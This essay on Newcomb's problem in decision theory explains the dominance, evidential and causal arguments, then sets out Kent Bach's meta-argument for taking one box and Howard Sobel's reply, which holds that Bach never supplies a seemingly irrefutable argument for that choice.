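# Kent Bach's One-Box Solution to Newcomb's Problem and Howard Sobel's Reply

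## Newcomb's problem and the case for each choice

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses among acts whose results are uncertain. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised it. Philosophers learned of it from Robert Nozick of Harvard, whose 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice" presented it as a conflict between two standard rules of choice.

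The chooser faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box (ONE) or both boxes (BOTH). The Predictor, a being with an excellent record of forecasting such choices, has already forecast this one. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected ONE and left that box empty if it expected BOTH. Nothing that happens now can change the contents. The chooser knows all of this and wants as much money as possible.

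| | The Predictor expected ONE | The Predictor expected BOTH |
|---|---|---|
| ONE | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| BOTH | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One box is transparent only for convenience. Schmidtz and Wright point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's version and that the structure of the problem is the same either way. Tossing a coin doesn't help the chooser, because the Predictor also leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the chooser will decide at random.

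That last rule appears in the commentary Nozick wrote for *Scientific American* after readers sent the magazine more than 650 pages of letters about the puzzle. The commentary takes up most of Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the problem, 89 were one-boxers, who think ONE is the rational choice, and 37 were two-boxers, who think BOTH is. Most of the rest thought the conditions or the Predictor were impossible. Five proposed ways to cheat.

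### The dominance argument

If the million is in the opaque box, BOTH brings $1,001,000 and ONE brings $1,000,000. If it is not, BOTH brings $1,000 and ONE brings nothing. BOTH dominates ONE, meaning that it brings $1,000 more in either case. The choice cannot change what the opaque box already holds, so the chooser should take both boxes.

One of Gardner's readers, a physicist, wondered whether an unopened box has definite contents, by analogy with the electron in quantum mechanics that goes through neither slit in particular. Nozick replied by imagining that the opaque box has a transparent back and that someone behind it has been looking in for a week. That person sees either a million dollars or nothing. Nozick saw no significant difference between this decision and the original, and from the observer's position it is hard to deny that taking both boxes yields an extra $1,000.

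The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who does not study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. His reasoning has the same form as the two-boxer's, and it is plainly bad, because studying affects whether he passes. A two-boxer therefore needs the further premise that the choice does not influence the contents of the box. The story seems to provide this premise, since the Predictor has already acted.

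Nozick noted that a proponent of the dominance argument expects to go home with $1,000. Two-boxers do not hope to outwit the Predictor; they take both boxes because they think the opaque box is almost certainly empty and that taking it alone would leave them with nothing.

### The evidential calculation

The case for ONE starts from the Predictor's record. Let it be right 99 per cent of the time about people who take one box, and equally often about people who take both, the figure that Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, also uses. Then 99 in 100 of those who take one box find the million, against 1 in 100 of those who take both. Weighting each prize by its probability given the choice yields an expected value for each option:

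ONE: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

BOTH: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The expected value of ONE is higher by $979,000. Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected value of this kind, which is the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome. The expected value of an act A is the sum, over the possible states S, of P(S given A) × the value of doing A in S. These conditional probabilities measure how likely the million is, supposing one learns of the choice.

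The Predictor does not have to be nearly this good. Let r be its accuracy. ONE is then worth 1,000,000r dollars, and BOTH is worth 1,000r + 1,001,000(1 − r), which comes to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r. ONE is worth more when

1,000,000r > 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r,

that is, when 2,000,000r > 1,001,000, or r > 0.5005. With a Predictor that does no better than a coin toss, BOTH is worth $1,000 more. Give it an edge of one tenth of a percentage point and ONE is ahead. Many of Gardner's correspondents did this sum, and having done it saw no problem left.

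The exact cutoff assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much to the chooser as the last. The political scientist William Riker suggested in response to Gardner's column that one-boxers and two-boxers choose differently because they value money differently. Nozick was not persuaded, because two people can make all the same choices among ordinary gambles and still choose differently in Newcomb's problem. Their choices among ordinary gambles are how one would measure what money is worth to them.

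The phrase "99 per cent accurate" is also ambiguous, a point Schmidtz and Wright credit to the philosopher Isaac Levi. The calculation needs the probability of the forecast given the choice, but a track record might instead give the probability of the choice given the forecast, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose the Predictor expects 900 of 1,000 players to take both boxes and 100 to take one, and nine in ten forecasts of each kind are right. Then 90 of the players expected to take both boxes will take only one, as will 90 of those expected to take one. A player who takes one box therefore has only an even chance of the million, although 90 per cent of the forecasts were correct. The usual statement of the problem and the calculations above treat the accuracy figure as the probability of the forecast given the choice.

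Dominance disappears if the columns of the table are relabeled "the Predictor is right" and "the Predictor is wrong". ONE then pays $1,000,000 if the Predictor is right and nothing if it is wrong, while BOTH pays $1,000 if it is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong. Neither option is better in both columns. The payoffs are the same in both tables, so the choice of table cannot settle the matter without a reason to prefer one way of dividing up the possibilities.

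Nozick had once considered using dominance only where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and otherwise using expected value with conditional probabilities. That rule favours ONE, but he gave it up because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes people in their thirties, and anyone who inherits the gene for it also inherits a tendency toward scholarship. T had neither. The man would somewhat rather be an academic than a baseball player, whether or not he has the gene. But becoming an academic would be evidence that S was his father and that he will die young, so he chooses baseball. His choice of career is evidence about who his father was but has no effect on it, and Nozick thought the man's reasoning "perfectly wild".

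Nozick did not regard the parallel as a proof. He thought that anyone who relies on such a parallel should explain why one case is clear and the other hard, because whatever makes the difference might also be a reason to decide them differently. He held one-boxers to the same standard when they compared the problem to one in which the chooser openly moves first. Still, the career case shows that conditional probabilities can be a poor guide when the act has no influence on the events whose probabilities they give.

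### The causal calculation

Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that can be expected to cause the best outcome. Stalnaker gave an early version in a letter of May 1972, later published as *Letter to David Lewis* (1980). He replaced the probability of a state S given an act A with the probability of the conditional "if I did A, S would happen". An act can be a sign of a good state without helping to bring it about, and Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich" would count such a sign as a reason to act.

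Let p be the chooser's probability that the million is in the opaque box. The two options are then worth

ONE: 1,000,000p

BOTH: 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

BOTH is worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of p. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells prove that this holds whatever the chooser believes about the Predictor, as long as the chooser knows that the choice does not causally affect what the box contains.

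The same p appears in both lines, where the evidential calculation had 0.99 in one and 0.01 in the other, because the choice does not affect what is in the box. The Predictor filled it or left it empty before the choice. If the million is there, it would be there whichever option the chooser took. So "if I took one box, the million would be there" and "if I took both, the million would be there" are true in exactly the same circumstances and have the same probability, p.

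The choice can still be evidence about whether the million is there. Someone who has just settled on BOTH should think the million very unlikely, and Stalnaker accepted that such a person would be rational to bet against finding it. But the same lower p is then used in the calculations for both choices.

| Probability that the million is there | ONE | BOTH |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
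| 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

The evidential calculation compares the $990,000 in the top row with the $11,000 in the bottom row. A causal decision theorist thinks this compares two different boxes, one probably full and one probably empty, when the chooser has only one in front of him. An evidential decision theorist thinks it is the right comparison, because people who take one box nearly always turn out to be in the top row. Spencer and Wells observe that neither side's calculation can persuade the other, since one-boxers typically reject the causal rule and two-boxers the evidential one.

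### Two readings of "if I took one box I would be rich"

Stalnaker's proposal relies heavily on "if I were to" statements, which are hard to evaluate. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, borrowed an example to show why. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack surely would not help. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after a quarrel. If he were to ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is usually generous, would help.

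The second answer relies on a *backtracking* conditional, one that lets the past differ to fit the supposed act. A *non-backtracking* reading keeps the past fixed, so the quarrel still took place, Jim somehow swallows his pride, and Jack turns him down. Lewis held that the non-backtracking reading is standard, but that some conversations favour the backtracking one. He also noticed that backtracking conditionals tend to use "would have to have" instead of "would".

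Suppose a chooser is about to take both boxes, the opaque box is empty, and the chooser says, "If I took one box I would be rich." Without backtracking, this is false, because taking the empty box alone would bring nothing. If the million were there, the statement would be true, but so would "If I took both I would be $1,000 richer still". Either way, the comparison favours BOTH. With backtracking, the statement is true, because if the chooser took one box, the Predictor would have to have foreseen it, and the million would be there. "If I took both I would get only $1,000" is also true, so the sensible choice seems to be ONE.

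Two-boxers can accept the indicative conditional "If I take one box I will be a millionaire," which describes what to expect on learning that one has taken one box. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis thought that such indicatives convinced one-boxers. He was a two-boxer himself, convinced by the counterfactual that he would be $1,000 poorer if he took only one box.

Ordinary English does not obviously support the two-boxer's reading of these conditionals. *Two-boxing is irrational* claims that a chooser who is still undecided can reasonably assert "if I were to one-box I would get a million", and it cites Kent Bach for an everyday conditional that speakers readily hear as backtracking. Dorst goes further and applies a formula like Stalnaker's to conditionals that hold the Predictor's accuracy fixed. Suppose the Predictor is right and would also have been right had the chooser done otherwise.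 Then "if I took one box, the million would be there" has probability 1, and "if I took both, the million would be there" has probability 0. The formula, which was supposed to recommend BOTH, therefore values ONE at $1,000,000 and BOTH at $1,000.

Dorst concludes that conditionals are an unreliable measure of causal influence, not that the choice causes the deposit. If he went to the zoo today, for the only time in his life, it would have been true a year ago that he was a year away from going, but nobody thinks the visit causes anything a year earlier. A causal decision theorist can reply that the formula was never meant for conditionals of this kind, and Spencer and Wells stipulate the non-backtracking reading when they define causal expected value. The stipulation is legitimate, but it means that a causal decision theorist cannot use the formula alone to show a one-boxer that this reading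 is the one to act on.

Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, describes a view held by many philosophers, that ONE seems rational if the forecast depends counterfactually on the choice, and that otherwise the dominance argument appears to vindicate BOTH. John Martin Fischer disagreed, claiming that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking conditionals and keep the dominance argument. Carlson called Fischer's argument ingenious but tried to show that it fails.

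The philosopher Kent Bach calls the two choices ONE (taking one box) and BOTH (taking both boxes). He published his case for ONE in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* in 1987. Jordan Howard Sobel, a philosopher at the University of Toronto's Scarborough College, replied in the same journal with *Kent Bach on Good Arguments* (1989).

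## Bach's argument that only one box can be a solution

In the opening lines of "Newcomb's Problem: The $1,000,000 Solution", reproduced on the philosophers' directory PhilPeople, Bach wrote that most people find one choice obvious at first but easily lose their confidence, while a few feel torn from the start. He had been torn for years until a "metaargument", an argument about which arguments for taking one box or both are worth using, made one choice seem obvious to him. But when he imagined actually facing the boxes, he began to worry that he might feel ambivalent at the last minute.

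The argument runs as follows. The page numbers are those of the passages in Bach's paper that Sobel quotes.

1. The Predictor makes its forecasts by feeding a psychological profile of the chooser into a powerful psychological theory (p. 413). It can therefore anticipate the chooser's reasoning as well as the choice.
2. If the chooser is going to act on an argument for BOTH, the Predictor has almost certainly foreseen this, and the opaque box is empty.
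3. A solution to Newcomb's problem must be a seemingly irrefutable argument, and its use must also be likely to bring at least $1,000,000 (p. 412).
4. So there is no good argument for BOTH (p. 414).
5. Any argument for ONE will do, on the assumption that the Predictor foresaw its use (p. 424).

Step 2 and the second sentence of step 1 are reconstructions. Bach needs something like them, because otherwise how the Predictor makes its forecasts would not matter to the argument. Sobel summarises the conclusion as the claim that every Newcomb problem with this kind of Predictor has a solution for ONE and none for BOTH.

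### Foreseeing the reasoning as well as the choice

Bach's argument depends on how the Predictor makes its predictions, which doesn't matter in the usual story as long as its record is excellent. Suppose 1,000 people take both boxes and the Predictor is right about 990 of them. The other ten get $1,001,000 each. If those ten are a random sample of the two-boxers, every argument for BOTH has a very poor record. But all ten may have used the same odd argument, which occurred to nobody else. Then everyone who used that argument would have become a millionaire, and the Predictor would still be 99 per cent accurate about two-boxers.

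Bach concluded that there is no good argument for BOTH, so he needs a Predictor that is reliable about the people who use each argument for BOTH, including arguments that no philosopher has thought of yet. A Predictor that relied on age and occupation might not meet this requirement, but one that used a detailed profile and a good theory of how people think plausibly would. It could know the chooser well enough to tell what will occur to her and what she will find convincing, even if it didn't know the argument beforehand. Still, even a powerful theory could be unreliable about people who use a particular argument, so step 2 is a somewhat stronger assumption than the usual one that the Predictor is nearly always right.

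The natural way to try to beat this Predictor is to reason to ONE, prepare to take one box, and switch to BOTH at the last moment. (This example is not Bach's, although his worry about last-minute ambivalence comes close to it.) If the chooser was already planning the switch when the Predictor studied her, the plan was part of the psychology it studied. If she sincerely meant to take one box but changed her mind at the last moment because of the dominance argument, she was already the sort of person who would do that. Either way, the Predictor should have forecast BOTH, and she gets $1,000.

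A fallible Predictor might miss some of these switches. Let m be the probability that it misses one and fills the box. Someone who is going to switch can then expect, in dollars,

1,001,000m + 1,000(1 − m) = 1,000,000m + 1,000.

Someone who sticks with ONE can expect $990,000 if the Predictor is right about such people 99 per cent of the time. A switcher does better only if m, the probability that the Predictor mistakes a switcher for a steady one-boxer, is greater than 0.989. It is hard to see how a Predictor with a powerful psychological theory could recognise almost all steady one-boxers and yet mistake about 99 in 100 switchers for them.

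Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagined a professor who had correctly forecast every choice, even those made at the last moment and as randomly as people could manage. Anyone who opened both boxes found a note in the opaque one saying that the professor had predicted this and left no money there. Leslie granted that such a record could seem to give strong grounds for ONE, but added that the grounds for BOTH could seem as strong as ever. A two-boxer would say that the grounds for BOTH were just as strong in the switcher's case, because her opaque box was empty and switching got her $1,000 that she would otherwise have left behind.

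She lacked a full box, and to get one she would have had to be a different kind of person when the Predictor studied her. Burgess, in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, sees an important similarity here with the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 if at midnight you intend to drink a certain toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm, and you get the money whether or not you drink it. You have an excellent reason to form the intention, but by the afternoon you seem to have no reason to drink. Two-boxers can treat ONE in the same way: it is profitable to be someone who will take one box, but not to take one box once the forecast is in. But a chooser who accepts this beforehand, and will act on it, is someone who will take both boxes, and Bach's Predictor would notice that.

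### "Rather be right than rich"

Step 3 comes from a passage in which Bach mocked two-boxers who admit that takers of BOTH almost always get $1,000 and takers of ONE almost always get $1,000,000, and who lament that rational people do so much worse than irrational ones. "Evidently they would rather be right than rich," he wrote. Bach thought that, for all their "logical scruples", they had "a curiously low standard of what constitutes a good argument". They were satisfied once an argument looked irrefutable, but he wanted it to work as well.

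Most two-boxers would reject this description, since they want the money as much as anyone does. The joke works only if two-boxers could have been rich by choosing differently, which they deny. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives their standard reply in a blog post titled *Why Ain'cha Rich?* He says that the one-boxers who got a million had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while the two-boxers who got a thousand had a choice between $1,000 and nothing. Bach's remark also assumes that we should judge an argument by how well the people who follow it do. That is a reasonable way to judge an investment strategy when everyone starts with the same options, but whether the choosers here do so is part of the dispute.

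The first condition on a solution concerns how well the argument has stood up to criticism so far, since an argument can seem irrefutable and still contain a mistake that nobody has spotted. The second condition has nothing to do with the argument's quality. A man might take one box because his grandmother told him never to be greedy. If the Predictor knows about the grandmother, the man will almost certainly get the million, and his reasoning meets the second condition as well as any philosopher's would. This is what step 5 amounts to. It doesn't follow that his reasoning is a solution, since hardly anyone would find it irrefutable. Sobel objects that Bach never produces an argument for ONE that meets the first condition.

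### How the meta-argument differs from the evidential calculation

The evidential calculation argues directly for ONE from premises about prizes and probabilities, whereas Bach's premises and conclusion are about arguments. He does not have to find a false premise or an invalid step in the dominance argument. Even if that argument seems irrefutable, it fails his test because the people who act on it almost always find the opaque box empty. The evidential calculation is among the arguments for ONE that he could recommend.

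The two can also disagree. Put $900,000 in the transparent box instead of $1,000, and let the Predictor be right 90 per cent of the time about each kind of chooser. The evidential values are

ONE: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

BOTH: 0.9 × $900,000 + 0.1 × $1,900,000 = $1,000,000

so evidential decision theory recommends BOTH. But someone who uses an argument for ONE still has a 90 per cent chance of getting at least $1,000,000, and someone who uses an argument for BOTH has only a 10 per cent chance. By the second condition, only an argument for ONE could be a solution. Bach chose his threshold for the usual prizes and might well choose another for these. But as it stands, the condition takes account only of how likely the chooser is to reach a million, and ignores what she gets if she falls short or how far she might go over.

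With the usual prizes, the meta-argument and the calculation agree, but they share the weakness of relying on probabilities that change with what the chooser does. Causal decision theorists instead hold fixed the probability p that the million is already in the box. An argument for ONE then brings at least $1,000,000 with probability p, and so does an argument for BOTH, because a full box makes either user a millionaire. The second condition therefore no longer favours ONE. Bach's result depends on the probability of the million *given* that the chooser uses the argument, which is about 0.99 for an argument for ONE and 0.01 for an argument for BOTH. Sobel suspected that Bach meant something like this, and that an argument "likely to pay off" is one whose use would be evidence of a large payoff.

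If so, the meta-argument is unlikely to change the mind of anyone who has thought about the direct arguments. A two-boxer who doesn't accept that taking one box is a good choice because it is evidence of getting a million has no more reason to accept that an argument is good because using it is such evidence. Bach can define a solution as he likes, but to get from "only ONE has a solution" to "take one box", he needs the further premise that a rational chooser acts only on solutions, and a two-boxer can reject that premise.

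### Backtracking conditionals

One way to resist the causal calculation is to say that the contents of the box would have been different if the choice had been. Bach's paper gives an example of the kind of conditional this requires, which Harold Noonan borrows in *Two-boxing is irrational*. A man who is obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep went to bed at midnight and got up at 8. He says, "If I had got up at 6, I would have gone to bed at 10." Most people who know his habits would agree, even though he went to bed before he got up. In Newcomb's problem, the Predictor's reliability takes the place of the man's habit, and the corresponding conditional is "If I were to take one box, the Predictor would have predicted that I would."

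Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose 1978 paper helped found causal decision theory, read such conditionals without backtracking. They therefore held that this conditional and its counterpart for taking both boxes cannot both be true, even if the Predictor is infallible, meaning that its predictions are in fact always correct.

The meta-argument does not need backtracking, since step 2 requires only that an argument's use be good evidence of the forecast. The choice need not influence the past for this to hold, because the chooser's psychology accounts for both the forecast and the reasoning. In this respect Bach's Predictor differs from the one in another defence of ONE from 1987, by the philosopher of religion William Lane Craig. Craig used Newcomb's problem to illustrate the puzzle of divine foreknowledge and human freedom, and held that what the being foreknew depends counterfactually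 on the later choice. A being with foreknowledge could be right about a choice that nothing in the chooser's character made likely, but Bach's Predictor could not be expected to be, since it has only a profile and a theory to go on.

The sleeper example is good evidence that people understand and accept backtracking conditionals, but it is less helpful as a guide to choice. Suppose the sleeper went to bed at midnight, his alarm goes off at 6, and he wishes he had slept for eight hours. It may be true in the backtracking sense that if he got up now he would have gone to bed at 10, but he would still be foolish to get up in order to have had more sleep.

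The sleeper remembers going to bed at midnight, whereas the chooser does not know what is in the box. If he forgets, getting up at 6 becomes good evidence that he has slept for eight hours, but it still cannot lengthen his sleep. A one-boxer might answer that the sleeper can already learn from how tired he is most of what he would learn from getting up, whereas the chooser has no separate clue about the box. That is less clear with Bach's Predictor, because a chooser who notices which argument is starting to persuade her already has a clue about what the Predictor foresaw.

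## Sobel's reply: what makes a practical argument good

In the seven-page "Kent Bach on Good Arguments", Sobel used two passages from Bach's paper, including the "rather be right than rich" passage, to make some observations about practical arguments, which are arguments about what to do. He was interested in the different senses in which such arguments can "work" and be "good". He put his criticism of Bach's solution in a note and called it "somewhat beside the object of this paper".

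Sobel was a two-boxer, but in the note he argued only that Bach's case for ONE is incomplete, and he gave no new argument for BOTH. If he was right, two-boxers could keep their view. He later included the note as chapter 6 of *Taking Chances* (1994), a collection of his essays on rational choice, in the part called "Problems for Evidential Decision Theory".

### Good arguments and profitable ones

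Sobel distinguishes three senses in which a practical argument can be good, which he labels good1, good2 and good3. In his notes he uses the labels without restating the definitions, but he explains how Bach's standard differs from all three. An argument can seem irrefutable without being good1. Sobel suspected that by an argument "likely to pay off" Bach meant one whose use would be evidence of a large payoff. If so, being likely to pay off is different from being good2 or good3. A solution in Bach's sense is therefore good in a fourth way that is not a simple compound of the other three.

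Bach's reasons support only the claim that people who act on arguments for BOTH seldom get rich, and most two-boxers would agree with that. But his conclusion, "There is no good argument for BOTH", sounds like the much stronger claim that every such argument contains a mistake.

An argument can meet Bach's payoff condition and still be invalid, as an example that is not Sobel's shows. A wealthy patron likes this inference: if it has rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it has rained. He is very good at predicting who will accept it, and yesterday he paid $1,000,000 to everyone he expected to accept it. Nearly everyone who accepts the inference therefore has the money, and almost no one who objects that a street-cleaning truck may have gone past has it. The inference meets the payoff condition, but it is invalid because a truck can wet the street on a dry day.

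Since the patron paid yesterday, accepting the inference today is a sign that one got the money but does nothing to produce it. If he paid people after they accepted, accepting would earn the money, and anyone who could bring herself to accept would have a reason to. "Likely to pay" could describe either arrangement. Newcomb's problem is like the first, in which the patron has already paid.

Bach could fairly answer that the patron's inference is about the weather, so the money has no bearing on whether it is a good inference. An argument for ONE is about how to get money, so its users' winnings look more relevant, although two-boxers deny that choosing ONE made anybody richer. The patron's case shows that an argument can be both profitable and bad, but it does not settle whether arguments for ONE are like his inference.

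### The missing argument for ONE

In his main objection, Sobel grants Bach's claims about money and supposes that every argument for ONE pays, provided the Predictor foresaw its use. But a solution must also seem irrefutable, and Sobel says that Bach gives no reason to think that any argument for ONE seems irrefutable.

Sobel describes an "extreme opposite view" on which every argument for ONE, once clarified and reduced to its fundamentals, contains some "obvious error", a phrase he takes from Corliss Swain's 1988 paper "Cutting a Gordian Knot". He thinks that most two-boxers hold this view, even if they rarely express it, and that Bach did nothing to counter it.

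The extreme view is hard to establish. A two-boxer might say, for instance, that the evidential calculation obviously goes wrong by using two different probabilities for the million, but many of Gardner's readers were satisfied with that calculation. If there is an error, it can be obvious only after someone has pointed it out, and perhaps only to people who already think that a choice should be judged by its effects. Sobel doesn't try to establish the extreme view, and he doesn't need to, since it was Bach who said that ONE has a solution.

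Here is how a two-boxer of this sort would apply Bach's conditions.

| | Does any argument for it seem irrefutable? | Is using an argument for it likely to bring at least $1,000,000? |
|---|---|---|
| ONE | No | Yes |
| BOTH | Yes | No |

A solution needs a "yes" in both columns, and neither choice has a "yes" in both. Bach agrees with the right-hand column. He needs to change the "No" for ONE, and showing that BOTH fails does not change it. He could reach ONE by elimination if he knew that one of the two choices had a solution, but Sobel complains that Bach never took seriously the possibility that neither does.

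Someone can think that neither choice has a solution in Bach's sense and still think that one is rational. Two-boxers think the rational choice is BOTH, but they doubt that any argument for it will make its users rich. Sobel believed that some problems about predicted choices have no rational answer, though he did not think this of Newcomb's problem. Fischer (2001), reviewing Sobel's book *Puzzles for the Will*, mentions the Samarra Problem as an example. Its name recalls the tale of a man who flees from Death to the town where Death expects to meet him. According to Sobel, no choice in that problem could survive the chooser's reflection on having made it.

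I think Sobel goes too far only in adding that *all* two-boxers believe there is no solution, even with his proviso that it is uncertain what Bach means by "solution."

If most but not all two-boxers think the arguments for ONE contain obvious errors, the rest may think the errors are subtle. One of them might admit that she can't say what is wrong with the evidential calculation. She would write "Yes" where the table has "No", and for her ONE would have a solution in Bach's sense, although she thinks it is the wrong choice. This helps Bach less than it might seem to, because if a mistaken argument can be a solution, a two-boxer can grant him his solution and still take both boxes.

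Who must find the argument irrefutable also matters. If only the chooser counts, a convinced one-boxer has a solution but a convinced two-boxer doesn't, and Bach has told us more about the choosers than about the problem. If every competent philosopher counts, the "Yes" for BOTH is doubtful too. Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, but they reject the causal dominance principle, the crucial premise of the standard argument for BOTH. They offer counterexamples to it and argue for BOTH in a different way.

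### Could the meta-argument fill the gap?

Bach's best answer is probably that the meta-argument is itself the argument Sobel asked for. Bach found it convincing, and if the Predictor foresaw that he would act on it, it would pay as well as any other argument for ONE. Sobel had allowed that such an argument could be a meta-argument, since he said that Bach had given no reason to think that any argument for ONE seems irrefutable, whether "first-order, meta-, meta-meta-, or what have you".

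The meta-argument is supposed to show that ONE has a solution, but it needs the premise that some argument for ONE seems irrefutable. If the meta-argument is the only example, the premise is true only for people whom the meta-argument already convinces. Sobel noticed that the premise lacked support, so the meta-argument did not seem irrefutable to him and could not serve as the example that would support the premise. An argument can legitimately be an example of its own conclusion. For instance, one can prove that short arguments exist by giving a short one, because an argument's length, unlike its seeming irrefutable, doesn't depend on whether it persuades anyone.

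Bach could avoid this by leaving solutions out and arguing for ONE directly. The following version is a reconstruction:

1. One should act on the kind of argument whose use is likely to pay best.
2. Arguments for ONE are of that kind.
3. So one should choose ONE.

If "likely to pay" means that using the argument is good evidence of a large payoff, then premise 2 is true, but a two-boxer will reject premise 1 for the same reason he rejects the evidential calculation. If it means that using the argument can be expected to bring about a large payoff, a two-boxer can accept premise 1 but will reject premise 2, because using an argument cannot change what is in the box.

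A backtracking conditional would not solve this problem for Bach. Even Noonan, who defends ONE in *Two-boxing is irrational*, thinks that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate how to read the conditional in their causal calculation. A one-boxer then still has to explain why the chooser should not follow that calculation.

So the direct version assumes what is in dispute. A one-boxer can make a similar complaint about the dominance argument, since it persuades only people who already think a choice should be judged by what it causes. But Bach offered the meta-argument to get past the deadlock between the direct arguments, and it seems to lead back to the same disagreement.

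### Gauthier and "whatever works"

Sobel compares Bach with David Gauthier, the author of *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier held that a disposition to choose in a certain way is rational if a person who has it can expect to do at least as well as she would with any other disposition. He was mainly interested in cooperation. People offer better bargains to someone they expect to keep them, so she benefits from being that kind of person. Gauthier thought it rational for her to keep a bargain even when she could now gain by breaking it.

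Applied to Newcomb's problem, this seems to favour ONE, since people disposed to take one box usually end up much richer. Sobel suggests that if Gauthier's writings contain a meta-argument for ONE, it is simpler than Bach's. ONE would be the rational solution solely because there is an argument for it that "works3", whether or not that argument seems irrefutable. Sobel says only that, in Gauthier's writings, rationality in particular choices can seem to be "whatever works3". The comparison suggests that an argument works3 if people disposed to act on it do well, though this is a guess at Sobel's meaning.

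The simpler argument avoids Sobel's objection to Bach because it does not require a seemingly irrefutable argument for ONE. But it also leaves no reason to prefer a philosopher's argument to a grandmother's advice about greed, if the Predictor can foresee someone using either.

A causal decision theorist can agree that it is worth becoming a one-boxer before the Predictor makes its forecast, since this will probably cause the Predictor to fill the box. But Gauthier's view also requires that acting on a profitable disposition is rational, which a two-boxer will not accept.

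### Sobel's causal view

Sobel's own reasons for BOTH are in his other writings. Schwarz explains in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* that Sobel defined the expected value of an act with a special "if I were to" conditional. In this sense, "If I did A, B would be the case" is true when either B is already the case and would remain so if I did A, or B is not the case but A would cause it.

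Neither choice would cause the million to appear or disappear, so this definition gives BOTH its usual advantage of $1,000.

Schwarz thinks the definition is faulty. In Sobel's formula, B is a whole possible world, a complete way for things to be, and most of what happens in a world is not a consequence of anyone's present act. Read strictly, the formula includes only the world in which the chooser actually does the act, so acts she is unlikely to choose get values close to zero. Suppose she can have $1 or 50 cents and is 90 per cent sure that she will take the 50 cents. Under the formula, taking the dollar has a value of 10 cents (0.1 × $1) and taking the 50 cents has a value of 45 cents (0.9 × $0.50), so the smaller sum ranks higher.

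Schwarz doubts that Sobel meant this. If the causal clause adds nothing to the ordinary non-backtracking conditional, the problem disappears and the theory becomes the familiar one of Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper. That theory also recommends BOTH, so the criticism counts against Sobel's definition but not against his choice to take both boxes.

Sobel recommended BOTH whether the Predictor merely never makes a mistake or could not possibly make one. Fischer recommends BOTH in the first case and ONE in the second. Sobel thought Fischer's own principle should have led him to say that, in the second case, whatever the chooser does is rational by default.

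His view also did not depend on dominance. In *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986), Sobel called the dominance of BOTH "incidental". He cared that the causal and evidential theories recommend different acts, and that the act the causal theory recommends is "plainly rational". He described the Popcorn Problem to show that this can happen without dominance.

A man in a theatre wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He is also nearly sure that the word POPCORN flashes on the screen, too fast for him to notice, when and only when popcorn is available. He thinks that he is highly suggestible and that he will go for popcorn only if the signal influences him. His going would therefore be a nearly certain sign that there is popcorn.

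| | There is popcorn | There is no popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Very good | Very bad |
| Don't go | Bad | So-so |

Neither act dominates, because going is better if there is popcorn and worse if there isn't. Sobel gives no exact figures, but suppose the four outcomes are worth 100, −100, −10 and 0. Let the probability of popcorn be 0.99 if the man goes, 0.01 if he doesn't, and about 0.02 overall, since he is nearly sure that he will stay in his seat. The evidential values are

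Go: 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−100) = 98

Don't go: 0.01 × (−10) + 0.99 × 0 = −0.1

whereas the causal calculation uses the overall probability for both acts:

Go: 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × (−100) = −96

Don't go: 0.02 × (−10) + 0.98 × 0 = −0.2

Sobel thought it plain that the man should stay where he is, since he is nearly sure that there is nothing to buy.

Sobel used the case against Ellery Eells, who had defended evidential decision theory. On Eells's account, a rational chooser notices which way she is leaning, treats that as evidence, recalculates, and continues until nothing changes. By then the act gives her no new evidence about the state of the world. In Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory would then recommend BOTH, because BOTH dominates, and so would agree with causal decision theory.

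Sobel granted, for the sake of argument, that the process ends in this way, but in the theatre it still ends with the wrong act. The first calculation favours going, so the man leans toward going, takes this as a sign of popcorn, and finds going more attractive. He starts out nearly sure that there is no popcorn and finishes nearly sure that there is. In *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles* (1991), Sobel again argued that even ideal followers of the two theories would act differently in some problems without dominance.

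A defender of Eells might object that if the man can trace his leaning to his own arithmetic, the leaning is poor evidence of a hidden signal. Sobel mentions another version that avoids this objection. In it, the theatre manager reliably predicts what customers will do and stocks popcorn accordingly. The manager could have foreseen the arithmetic, much as Bach's Predictor foresees a chooser's reasoning. But in this version going is less clearly a mistake. Once the man is nearly sure that he will go, he should be nearly sure that the manager has stocked popcorn, and at that point going would be the right choice under causal decision theory too.

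## Do larger winnings or dominance show which choice is rational?

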